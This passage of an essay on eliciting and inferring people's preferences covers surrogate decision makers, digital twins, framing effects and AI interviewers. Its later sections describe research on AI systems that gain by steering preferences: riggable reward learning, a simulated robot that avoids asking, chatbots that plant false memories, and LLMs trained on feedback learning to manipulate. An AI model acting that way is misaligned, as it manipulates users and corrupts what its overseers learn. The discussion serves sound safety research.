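One critic replied that the same argument would count against physics. We can always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet preferring simple laws works well. Perhaps the sensible account of Ana is also the shortest, because her wants help produce her behaviour. This is a good reply to the conjecture, but it doesn't address the minus signs. We also need the theory for more than prediction. We can predict Ana's clicks without deciding which part of the model represents her wants, but we have to decide that if we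 intend to give her what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, because observation alone can't supply them. People make these assumptions all the time. For example, when a smoker begs for a cigarette, her friend may refuse because she had asked him not to give her any. One method they consider promising starts by assuming that a person is roughly rational, then adjusts the planner to fit her systematic mistakes.

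We could also look at how someone reaches a decision. A poker player who stays in the game when she could fold may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but her calculation is different. To tell which calculation she made, however, we would have to know which of her brain states represent the cards and which represent the opponent.

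Even if we ask Ana what she prefers, we still need assumptions, because her answers are behaviour too. We have to assume that she knows what she prefers and is trying to tell the truth. This is reasonable for most purposes, and it lets us test how well a model predicts what people say.

### Relatives and treatment choices

Doctors often need to know what a patient would want when the patient can't tell them. In many countries, a relative is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen, which is called substituted judgment. According to *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, this standard combines a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided with a moral claim that doctors should act on that decision.

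*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios and their relatives or chosen representatives tried to predict their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were right 68% of the time. Representatives chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help overall. But discussion was associated with greater accuracy in some individual studies, including one of 50 pairs reviewed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*.

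Even 68% may overstate how well representatives know a particular patient's preferences, because most people give the same answer to many of these questions. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients and their representatives considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. They agreed in 96% of cases, but only five patients would have refused the drug, and the representatives identified just one of them. Guessing "yes" for every patient would have been right in 97.5% of cases.

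In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a simple rule. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and patients' representatives were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed improving the rule with survey data on how people of different ages, religions and backgrounds answer. Later writers call such a system a patient preference predictor.

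Patients' own answers also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) found that in 10 of 25 studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Change was more common in studies that asked patients more often. These figures count patients who ever changed, while the 68% counts individual answers, so they aren't directly comparable. But the changes in patients' answers suggest that relatives' mistakes are only part of the problem.

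### A correct guess for the wrong reasons

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose fine-tuning a language model on material by or about one patient, such as emails, medical records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be. At the time, they knew of no one who had built or tested such a system.

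Training a model on a person's own writing is partly meant to answer an objection to predictors based on population data. Suppose a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state, and a predictor estimates that she would refuse tube feeding because most young women of her background would. The prediction may be right even if her age and background had nothing to do with her own thinking. Critics such as Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue that respecting her autonomy means deciding on the basis of her reasons and values. A model trained on her own writing comes closer to doing this, but it could still reach the right answer in a way she would reject.

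Earp and colleagues reply that we don't require relatives to explain a patient's preferences. If a husband reports that his wife once said she would refuse tube feeding, doctors take this seriously even if he never learned why. Many patients also find it hard to explain their own preferences. This is fair, but the husband's evidence is something his wife said about the decision, whereas a model might infer her choice from the films she watched.

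Marchegiani (2026) argues this point as a dilemma in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If a patient's records contain her views on the treatment, her family can read them, see the date and judge whether she was joking, but the model would lose that context. If the records don't contain her views, the model relies on patterns in the general population while sounding as though it knows her. Marchegiani suggests using AI to find the relevant passages and show them to the family word for word.

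Nobody can directly check a prediction for a patient who has permanently lost the ability to decide. Researchers can test the method only on people who can still answer, and who have to imagine a situation they aren't in. Predicting what Ana would want if she had never had the feed involves the same difficulty.

### Simulating a thousand people

In this research, a digital twin is a language model that uses information about a particular person to answer questions as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each person for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered survey and personality questions and played games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview,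 which shows how well people's first answers predict their later ones.

In the revised analysis, the researchers gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, except the answers it had to predict.

| What the twin predicted | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | The person, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers (exact matches) | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
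| Personality scores (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Choices in money games (average error, lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes. The best of these twins scores 92% on the survey by this measure. But giving everyone the most common answer would match 59.3% of the answers, for a score of 75%. The twins did learn something about individuals, though less than the 92% suggests.

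In the money games, the extra information didn't help. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the twins'. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. A twin built from an interview with Ana might therefore predict her answers to a survey about her feed better than it predicts what she opens late at night.

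These results partly answer Marchegiani. Interviewees stated the answer to only about one survey question in ten, but what they said gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. So a model can use personal evidence that a search for relevant quotations might miss. But some of these inferences have little to do with values, such as inferring that someone who mentions being a student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

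### Tests on new questions

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found smaller benefits from personal information. The study used digital twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that these twins had reached 71.7% accuracy in earlier tests, or 87.7% of people's own test-retest consistency (which implies a consistency of about 82%). Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared 164 of their responses with their twins' responses.

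Accuracy here means how close a twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin's answer of 6 scores 0.833 if the person answered 5. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographics, 0.734 for one given no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. The additional personal information helped more with predicting how people ranked relative to one another. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographics alone.

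Two methods can be equally accurate but differ in how well they rank people. Suppose two people of the same age and background rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only demographics predicts 3 for both, while their digital twins predict 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point for each person, but only the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

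The two projects differ in their models, questions and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Park and colleagues also repeated one of Peng and colleagues' tests, which measures whether a twin resembles its person more than it resembles a generic model. Twins built from interviews and surveys did, agreeing with their person 73% of the time and with the generic model 64%. But many of the questions they were tested on were similar to the ones they had been given. The new studies by Peng and colleagues covered a wider range of subjects, from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and may better indicate how twins do on unfamiliar ones. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise found that models predicting personality scores often stayed close to the population average, which can keep the average error low even when the predictions capture little about the individual.

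### Predicting the Ana who had the feed

Even if these problems disappeared and a twin predicted Ana's answers as well as she does herself, it would still be a twin of Ana after a year with the feed. Another woman might give exactly the same answers today but have become interested in politics through her job. Her twin would make the same predictions as Ana's and be equally accurate, although only Ana got her interest from a feed.

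We could ask Ana's twin what she would want if she had never had the feed. It would probably give a fluent answer, but we couldn't check it because we can't observe Ana without the feed. We could instead build the twin only from material that predates the app. This would tell us about her earlier preferences, but we would still have to simulate how they would have developed over a year with an election and no feed.

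That requires predicting how experiences change people, which twins have trouble doing. When Park and colleagues ran five experiments on both the participants and their twins, the twins built from interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly tended to stick with default options in a well-known experiment but not in a new one, probably because the underlying model was trained on text about the first. A twin with these faults could lead researchers to credit the feed with a change that mostly came from the election, or to miss an effect that nobody had yet published.

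A better method might be to train a model on people randomly assigned to go without a feed, then apply it to Ana's older records. Park and colleagues found that training on other participants' answers to the same questions raised accuracy to 75.2%. But training on people without a feed would need the year-long experiment that nobody has run, and it would estimate what people with Ana's history tend to want, which may not be what she would have wanted.

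### The same model in other hands

A model that is detailed enough to help detect manipulation could also help someone manipulate. An advertiser with a twin of Ana could test a thousand versions of a message on the twin, which doesn't get tired or suspicious and can't complain to anyone, and then send Ana only the version that worked best.

The advertiser can also use a less accurate model than the auditor needs. To build a baseline, an auditor has to estimate how much Ana would have read about politics if her year had gone differently. The advertiser only has to find out which message works better, and can correct the twin's mistakes by watching what she clicks. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the twins greatly exaggerated the effects but ranked them well, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real effect sizes. An advertiser would want twins that could rank persuasive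 messages equally well, but five experiments are too few to show that they can.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a system trying to give an irrational person what she wants could conclude that the best way to do so is to take control away from her. If Ana's app inferred that she wants to follow the housing plan but keeps getting distracted, it might decide to manipulate her into reading about it.

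Some safeguards limit who can use the model. Earp and colleagues suggest asking patients for consent, storing the data securely and running the model on local computers. Park and colleagues have not released their interviews or the twins built from them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* supports building personal models but lists psychological manipulation among their risks. It proposes safety limits that personalisation can't change. Such limits help if the company running the model follows them, but they don't bind someone who builds another model from the same data.

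Collecting a little less data may not make predictions much less accurate. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, the accuracy of twins built from interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

A company also can't rely on a twin to give permission on someone's behalf. Peng and colleagues found that twins rated online targeting as less intrusive than the people they represented did. If Ana's app asked her twin for permission to target her, the twin might agree when Ana would have refused.

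## Which ways of asking disturb the answers least?

The app has to ask Ana herself, because her twin might agree to targeting that she would refuse. Her answer will depend partly on how the app asks. Suppose it shows her a slider for how many articles in every ten should be about politics. If the slider starts at ten, she might drag it down to five, but if it starts at zero, she might stop at three. The starting position is a frame, which is a feature of the presentation that doesn't affect which option is better. Other frames include the wording, the order of the options, and the default, which is what people get if they do nothing.

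### Changing the frame

Survey researchers often randomise wording and order. If half of the app's users see the slider start at zero and half see it start at ten, each starting point affects only half of the answers in the average. But each user's answer still reflects the slider she saw, so randomising does little to show what Ana in particular prefers.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed relying only on choices that agree across frames. If Ana picks three with one slider and five with the other, we can't tell from their rule which she prefers. But six was available both times and she never picked it, so we can conclude that six is more than she wants, which may be all her friend needs to know.

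*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) tries to address two practical problems with the rule. First, researchers usually see each person choose in only one frame, so they can't tell whose choices would stay the same in another. Second, when there are only two options, such as joining a pension scheme or staying out, the rule gives no information about the people we were worried about, those whose choices change with the frame.

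### Who wants the pension?

Suppose a company randomly assigns new employees to one of two pension schemes. 80% end up enrolled when enrolment is the default, and 50% when it isn't. Assume also that a default never makes anyone choose the opposite option, so nobody enrols just because the company left them out.

The 50% who enrol when they have to sign up are acting against the default. They would therefore have stayed enrolled under the other scheme as well. Likewise, the 20% who opt out when the company enrols them would have stayed out if it hadn't. Because the company assigned people at random, we can apply both figures to the whole workforce:

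| Employees | If they must sign up | If they must opt out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to enrol | Enrol | Stay enrolled | 50% |
| Don't want to enrol | Stay out | Opt out | 20% |
| Follow the default | Stay out | Stay enrolled | 30% |

So 50% + 20% = 70% of employees choose consistently, and 50/70 of these, or about 71%, want to enrol. We can work this out even though each employee chose only once.

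Averaging the enrollment rates under the two schemes would give 65%, because the employees who follow the default would count half for enrolling and half against. Goldin and Reck point out that this difference could matter in a referendum. If a proposal needed a two-thirds majority, it would fail with 65% and pass with 71%.

The estimate assumes that consistent choices show what people want. If someone stays out under both schemes only because retirement seems far away, we would wrongly conclude that he doesn't want a pension. The assumption that nobody deliberately goes against the default could also be wrong. If a few employees always did, they would pull the estimate towards 50%, so the true share among consistent employees would be higher than 71%.

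To extend the 71% to the employees who follow the default, we have to assume that following it is unrelated to whether they want a pension. Without that assumption, we know only that the share of the whole workforce who want to enrol is between 50%, if none of the default-followers do, and 80%, if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to an American health care and insurance company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Enrolment was 49.1% among people hired before the change and 85.9% among those hired after it. By the same calculation, 63.2% chose consistently, and 77.7% of these wanted to enrol. But groups of employees who chose more consistently also tended to want the pension more, which is evidence that the 77.7% doesn't apply to everyone. The estimate for the whole workforce fell to 75.0% when Goldin and Reck assumed that default-followers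 want the same as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, and to 69.2% when they assumed that people follow the default because they have little at stake.

Another way to learn about default-followers is to make choosing easier and see what they do. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, 75 of every 100 customers choose consistently whether to share their data, and 40 of those 75 want to share. Suppose a simpler form raises these numbers to 95 and 45. Of the 20 customers who started choosing consistently, only 5 want to share. That is 25%, compared with 53% of the original 75, so it would have been a mistake to apply the 53% to everyone.

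### Hinting on purpose

Ana may also try to guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Researchers usually hide their purpose to prevent this, but they can't be sure it works. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead told people openly what answers they wanted from them.

In seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, researchers tested how hints changed answers on 11 standard tasks, such as deciding how much money to give to a stranger. With a weak hint, the researchers told participants that they expected people who read these instructions to give more, or less, than they normally would. With a strong hint, they said "You will do us a favor if you give more", or less. The gap between the answers of people given upward and downward hints averaged 0.13 standard deviations for weak hints and about 0.6 for strong ones. In individual tasks,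 it ranged from almost nothing to 0.29 with weak hints, and from 0.23 to 1.06 with strong ones.

The answer people would give without any cues lies between the two hinted answers if the accidental cues in an ordinary study are weaker than these deliberate hints and if people generally go along with hints. When de Quidt and colleagues had people do a task first without a hint and then with a strong one, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved the other way.

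If the number of political articles users ask for has a standard deviation of two, gaps of the same size would be about a quarter of an article with weak hints and 1.2 articles with strong ones. Both are too small to explain why someone who opens six political articles in ten asks for only three. But the 11 tasks were mostly games with small sums of money, and people may be more eager to please when asked about politics.

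The method can also bound the difference between two groups. In one task, people pressed keys for ten minutes, and paying them by results increased their effort. To find the smallest effect of pay consistent with the strong hints, the researchers compared paid people asked to do less with unpaid people asked to do more. The paid group still did more, by 0.23 standard deviations. Researchers could compare people with and without a feed in the same way. But these bounds account only for the wish to please, so they wouldn't remove the effect of a slider that starts at ten.

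### Making the honest answer pay

People may also misstate what they want in the hope of a better deal. In 1964, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published a procedure that removes this motive. Suppose the app offers Ana a filter that hides political quarrels for a month, and the filter is worth €4 to her. She states the most she would pay. The app then draws a whole-euro price at random from €1 to €10. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the filter at the price drawn. Otherwise, there is no sale.

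| Ana's stated maximum | Prices at which she buys | Average gain per draw |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | €1 and €2 | €0.50 |
| €4 (honest) | €1 to €4 | €0.60 |
| €6 | €1 to €6 | €0.30 |

The draw sets the price, so understating her maximum doesn't lower it. It could only make her miss the filter at €3, when she would have gained €1. If she overstates her maximum, she may have to pay €5 or €6 for a filter worth €4 to her. No figure gives her a higher average gain than her true maximum.

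The procedure gives her a reason to report the filter's value honestly, but it assumes that the filter already has a definite value to her. If she has no idea whether it is worth €2 or €7, she may take a cue from the range of prices and settle near the middle. Knowing that they might really have to pay did not stop the students' social security numbers from affecting what they offered for a keyboard.

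The procedure works only for things that someone can deliver, such as a month without quarrels, which the app can sell to Ana. It can't reward her answers about a version of last year without the feed, because nobody can sell her that.

### Briefings and discussion

Even if Ana answers honestly and has no wish to please, she may not have heard of the housing plan. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls to find out what people would think if they knew more about a subject and had talked it over. Organisers survey a random sample and give them briefing material. The participants discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the survey again.

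This replaces offhand answers with considered ones, but it gives the organisers a new way to influence people. A briefing on the housing plan might cover rents, building noise, the trees on the site or the council's record. Even if experts on both sides agreed that every sentence was accurate, the choice of topics would still suggest to readers what matters. The order could matter too, as it did when Ana learned about her rent and the ignored consultations. In the discussion, she will also hear more of the views held by the most talkative people in her group.

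Organisers can test for some of this by giving different groups different briefings. Suppose that groups whose briefing starts with rents end up wanting 2.1 political articles in ten on average. If groups whose briefing starts with the council's record want 1.9, the order hardly mattered. If they want 0.6, the organisers should report both figures, because the answer depends on how people were briefed. It also helps to survey some people twice without inviting them to the discussion, since news between the surveys may have changed everyone's mind. But these comparisons can't reveal the effect of a topic that every briefing left out.

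### Interviews by a language model

The writer of a fixed survey has to guess what will matter to Ana. An interviewer can follow up on what she says, and a language model can do this cheaply for thousands of people. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) had models ask people open questions and then predict their preferences. This was sometimes more accurate and less work for people than having them label examples or write instructions. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) added a statistical method for choosing the next question, but tested it only on simulated users choosing investments. Accurate predictions don't show that the questions left people's preferences unchanged, because a model that talks Ana into liking investigations will then correctly predict that she likes them.

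In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues used a chatbot to draw out people's values through stories about choices they had made. Asking Ana about one evening with the app gives her less room to describe the reader she would like to be. It may also reveal things that general questions miss, since *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) concludes that interviews elicit people's traits but not how they make decisions.

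If the chatbot then sums up her story and asks whether the summary is right, she may say yes to be agreeable. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports an experiment in which chatbots questioned 1,800 people, sorted their answers into categories and asked some of them to confirm the result. To reduce automatic agreement, the paper suggests showing people all the categories with the chatbot's choice already selected. But this replaces a yes/no question with a default, so it would be safer to show the list with nothing selected.

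### Do AI interviewers lead people?

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had an off-the-shelf voice model interview 15 students about AI. It often endorsed views that the students hadn't settled on. When one student suggested that companies might use AI to train new staff, the model replied that this could "definitely speed up learning processes", then asked about the downsides. Zhang and colleagues recommend that an AI interviewer praise people's effort rather than their claims. Instructions alone may not achieve this. The researchers had told the model to ask one question at a time, but of its turns with questions, 28.7% had more than one.

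People may not notice when an interviewer leads them. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) told their AI interviewer to stay neutral on migration, and their 571 German respondents rated it as impartial on average. But all the respondents took the survey after the interview, so the study had no comparison group to show whether the interview had changed their views. Before the study, the researchers also tried their prompts on a newer model, which asked far too many follow-up questions, so a company would need to retest its interviewer whenever it changed the model.

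Such tests are becoming easier. In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) count how often an interviewer suggests a desired answer, embeds an assumption or steers the person. They compared five AI interviewers in studies with 450 people and in simulated interviews. The simulations predicted the interviewers' behaviour well, including how often they asked leading questions (correlations of at least 0.74). Before an interviewer talks to real people, developers can therefore use simulations to check whether it asks leading questions. But the count doesn't measure how much those questions change people's answers.

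The best evidence comes from Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*. They randomly divided 2,243 American adults into five groups and asked about tariffs and about letting undocumented immigrants stay legally. They told the AI interviewer not to ask leading questions, but people who talked to it before answering the survey question on immigration were 0.35 points more supportive on a seven-point scale (95% interval 0.13 to 0.57). The interview made no such difference on tariffs.

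Other groups answered the survey question twice. On immigration, the share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher among people who had an AI interview after their first answer than among people who had no follow-up. A single fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", raised the share by 6 points. On tariffs, the increases were 8 and 3 points, and the 3-point increase could be due to chance. Both kinds of follow-up also seemed to make answers slightly more extreme, by less than a tenth of a point.

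Some of the change therefore probably comes from having to give reasons, whoever asks for them. The AI interviewer asked for more reasons and was also instructed to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments. The people it interviewed before they answered then read a reminder that they had now "thought it through". The experiment can't separate these effects. It also doesn't show which answer is closer to what people really think, because explaining a view may help someone know it better or may only make her more committed to it.

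An AI interviewer that misleads people can have a large effect, at least on memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), people answered misleading questions about an event they had witnessed. False memories made up 36.4% of responses when a generative chatbot asked the questions and confirmed wrong answers, compared with 21.6% when people answered the questions in a survey. If a chatbot asks Ana when the feed first made her angry, it may give her a memory of being angry.

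An AI interviewer also has advantages. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) suggests using one for sensitive subjects, such as money or sex, where people may give a human interviewer the answer that sounds good. Five of Zhang and colleagues' 15 students said they felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody was judging them. Other students told the AI less than they would have told a person because they felt no need to go into detail.

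### A protocol for Ana

These methods correct different distortions, so it makes sense to combine them. They should go in an order that leaves the most intrusive until last, because Ana can't forget a briefing once she has read it. A researcher with no stake in the answer could proceed as follows:

1. Save the app's logs and any old messages in which Ana mentions her reading. Later questions can't change these.
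2. Ask how many articles in ten she wants to be about politics, using a slider that starts at zero. Three weeks later, ask again with a slider that starts at ten. (Other users get the sliders in the opposite order.)
3. Have a language model interview her for a quarter of an hour about one article she was glad she had read and one she regretted. It asks one question at a time and offers no opinions. Then ask for her number again.
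4. Give her two one-page briefings on the housing plan, written by people who disagree about it, in random order. Ask for her number a final time.
5. Draw one of her four answers at random and set her feed to it for a month. Tell her about the draw at the start, so that she has a reason to answer honestly every time.

The researcher gives Ana no hints. Separate groups of users get the upward and downward hints, and their responses show how far a wish to please could move answers to this question.

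Suppose Ana asks for three political articles in ten with the first slider, four with the second, and three again after the interview. After the briefings she asks for four, two of them about the housing plan. Suppose also that the hints move other users' answers by a quarter of an article. We could then say that she wants three or four political articles in ten, fewer than the six she opens, and that the briefings mostly changed which ones she wants. If she had said two with the first slider and seven with the second, we should report that she has no settled number.

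This is still only what she wants after a year with the feed. To estimate the feed's effect, the researcher would have to put similar people who never had it through the same steps, ideally after assigning the feed at random. Any distortion that affects both groups equally then cancels out in the comparison.

Most of the cost is people's time. Austin and colleagues put the computing cost of an AI interview at less than one cent, but paid each participant $3. Their survey took a median of 14.5 minutes when it began with AI interviews and less than 7 minutes without them. Ana's steps would take about half an hour, or $6 per person at $12 an hour. For 500 people with the feed and 500 without, that comes to $6,000. Someone should also check a sample of the transcripts for leading questions, which would take about 17 hours for 100 transcripts at ten minutes each.

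Testing the hints takes more people, because small effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.13 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 930 people for each direction of hint. Each person would spend a minute answering one question, and paying all 1,860 would cost about $370.

Ana might also change her mind and be stuck for a month with a feed based on her old answer. The researcher could let her override that answer, but then a careless answer would have no consequences for her.

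## How can a system learn preferences without gaining by steering them?

The researcher who interviewed Ana had no stake in her answers. Ana's app would gain more from some answers than others if its developers scored it by how well it satisfies the preferences it learns, because some preferences are easier to satisfy. Suppose the app can find hundreds of political quarrels a day but only two or three good reports from her town. It can satisfy her almost every time if it learns that she wants quarrels, but it will often fall short if it learns that she wants local reporting. So it scores better if she ends up wanting quarrels, whatever she wanted before.

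*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) describes the same problem in an automated assistant. Its developers regularly ask the user how satisfied she is and train the assistant to increase her reported satisfaction. The assistant could learn to make her easier to satisfy, for instance by making her rate more generously or by giving her preferences that simple rules can describe.

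### A child asks for career advice

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn a reward function while pursuing it. In its example, a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer for good. Banking brings a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker", and medicine brings a reward of 1 if the parent says "doctor". A child who wants the largest reward would therefore rather hear "banker".

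Whether the child can do anything about that depends on the world it lives in, which here means what each parent would answer. Learning is uninfluenceable if the world settles how likely each reward function is to be the right one, so that the child's actions can only reveal it. For any reward function R and any history h of actions and answers,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | world) × P(world | h)

where the sum runs over all possible worlds. What the child hears can change how probable each world is, but not which career is right in that world.

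Learning is unriggable if no policy changes the expected result. This means that

Σ P(h | policy) × (average reward function after h)

comes to the same for every policy, where the sum runs over all histories and the average weights each reward function by its probability. This has to hold from every point in the process onwards. If some policy changes the sum, learning is riggable.

The same procedure, asking one parent and adopting the answer, can have any of these properties:

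| What the child knows about its parents | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

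If the parents agree, the child gets the same answer from either one. If they answer independently, choosing a parent doesn't change the odds of each career. But in one of the possible worlds, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the right career there depends on which parent the child asks, not only on the world. A child who knows that its parents disagree in this way can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

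A riggable learner will even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child loses one point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. It still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father scores higher under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable learner never makes this kind of sacrifice.

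Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the learning is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the system swaps the rewards and then loses on purpose.

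### The robot that avoids asking

Armstrong and colleagues also built a small simulation of the career example. A robot on a grid can go up one square to collect money, worth 10 if banking is right, or down one square to collect a stethoscope, worth 1 if medicine is right. The father stands one square to the left and the mother two squares to the right. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. Until the robot has asked a parent, its reward is an equal mix of the two reward functions. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

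In one version, both parents always say "doctor". If the robot asks the father and then fetches the stethoscope, it gets a reward of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If it goes straight for the money without asking, it credits itself with half of 10, minus 0.1 for the move, which is 4.9. So it learns not to ask. Since medicine is the right career, its true reward is −0.1, whereas going straight to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

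When the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the robot makes the opposite mistake. It walks to the mother and back before taking the money, for a reward of 9.5, when going directly would have earned 9.9. It makes the trip because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer, even if it can already predict it. When the parents answer independently, the robot asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 5.2, but its true average is 2.45 because the father is sometimes wrong.

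An app with this flaw could raise its score without lying to Ana. Suppose its developers count every quarrel she opens as half a success until she states a preference. If the app can predict that she would say no to quarrels, it scores best by never asking whether she wants them.

### What would have been in the envelope

One remedy is to have the system learn from something it can't affect. Armstrong and colleagues explain this with three instructions about an envelope:

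- Maximise the reward that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable, because the system can't change the past.
- Maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour. This is highly riggable, because the system can write its own.
- Maximise the reward that someone would have written in an hour's time if we had not turned you on. This is uninfluenceable again. The system can still put a note in the envelope, but the note tells it nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

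Designers can convert any learning procedure in this way. They choose a default policy and work out what the procedure would have learned under that policy in each possible world. In the simulation, the default was to walk to the mother, so the right career was whichever she would name, even if the robot never asked her. The converted robot went straight to the stethoscope when both parents favoured medicine.

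Ana's envelope would contain what she would have asked for if nobody had switched the app on. Finding that out is as hard as computing any other do-nothing baseline. The envelope also protects only what the system learns, not Ana. If it lists two articles on the housing plan, the app gains nothing by trying to change the list, but it might still gain by frightening her with a false report about her rent so that she reads them.

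The remedy also makes mistakes hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to get a great deal right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Suppose the envelope specifies three political articles in ten, and after a month Ana says this was a mistake. If the app ignores her, she is stuck with the error. If it accepts corrections, it gains when she makes one that is easy to satisfy, and it has all month to steer her toward one. Most people would probably accept some risk of rigging to keep the right to correct the app. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

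### Predictions that people then confirm

The robot's designers made its incentives obvious, but that doesn't show whether real systems can move people's answers. Researchers studied this question in recommender systems well before today's language models existed. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) found that when a system displays a predicted rating, people's own ratings move towards it.

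An earlier report of this work, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes the experiments. In one, 206 people watched the same episode of a comedy. Some first saw a made-up prediction that they would rate it 4.5 out of 5, and others saw one of 1.5. The first group gave it 3.48 on average and the second 2.78. Showing the prediction after the episode had about the same effect, so it probably influenced how people rated the episode more than how they experienced it. When the researchers said the system was at an early stage of development, the gap shrank to 0.25 and could have been due to chance. In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for every point by which the researchers had distorted the prediction.

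This pull toward the displayed prediction makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Ana would rate an article 3 without seeing a prediction, but the app shows her a prediction of 4. If the result for jokes also applies to articles, she rates it 3.35, and the app's error falls from 1 to 0.65 although it has learned nothing about her. The researchers chose the distortions, so the experiments don't show that a system would learn to exploit this effect. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) found that correcting the ratings afterwards works poorly, probably because the pull differs between people and between items. It recommends preventing the bias when collecting the ratings, and some ways of displaying predictions do this better than others.

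### Training on thumbs up

Language models can learn to exploit feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talk to users simulated by other language models. They trained it on the conversations that got an especially good or bad reaction, then repeated the process with the trained model.

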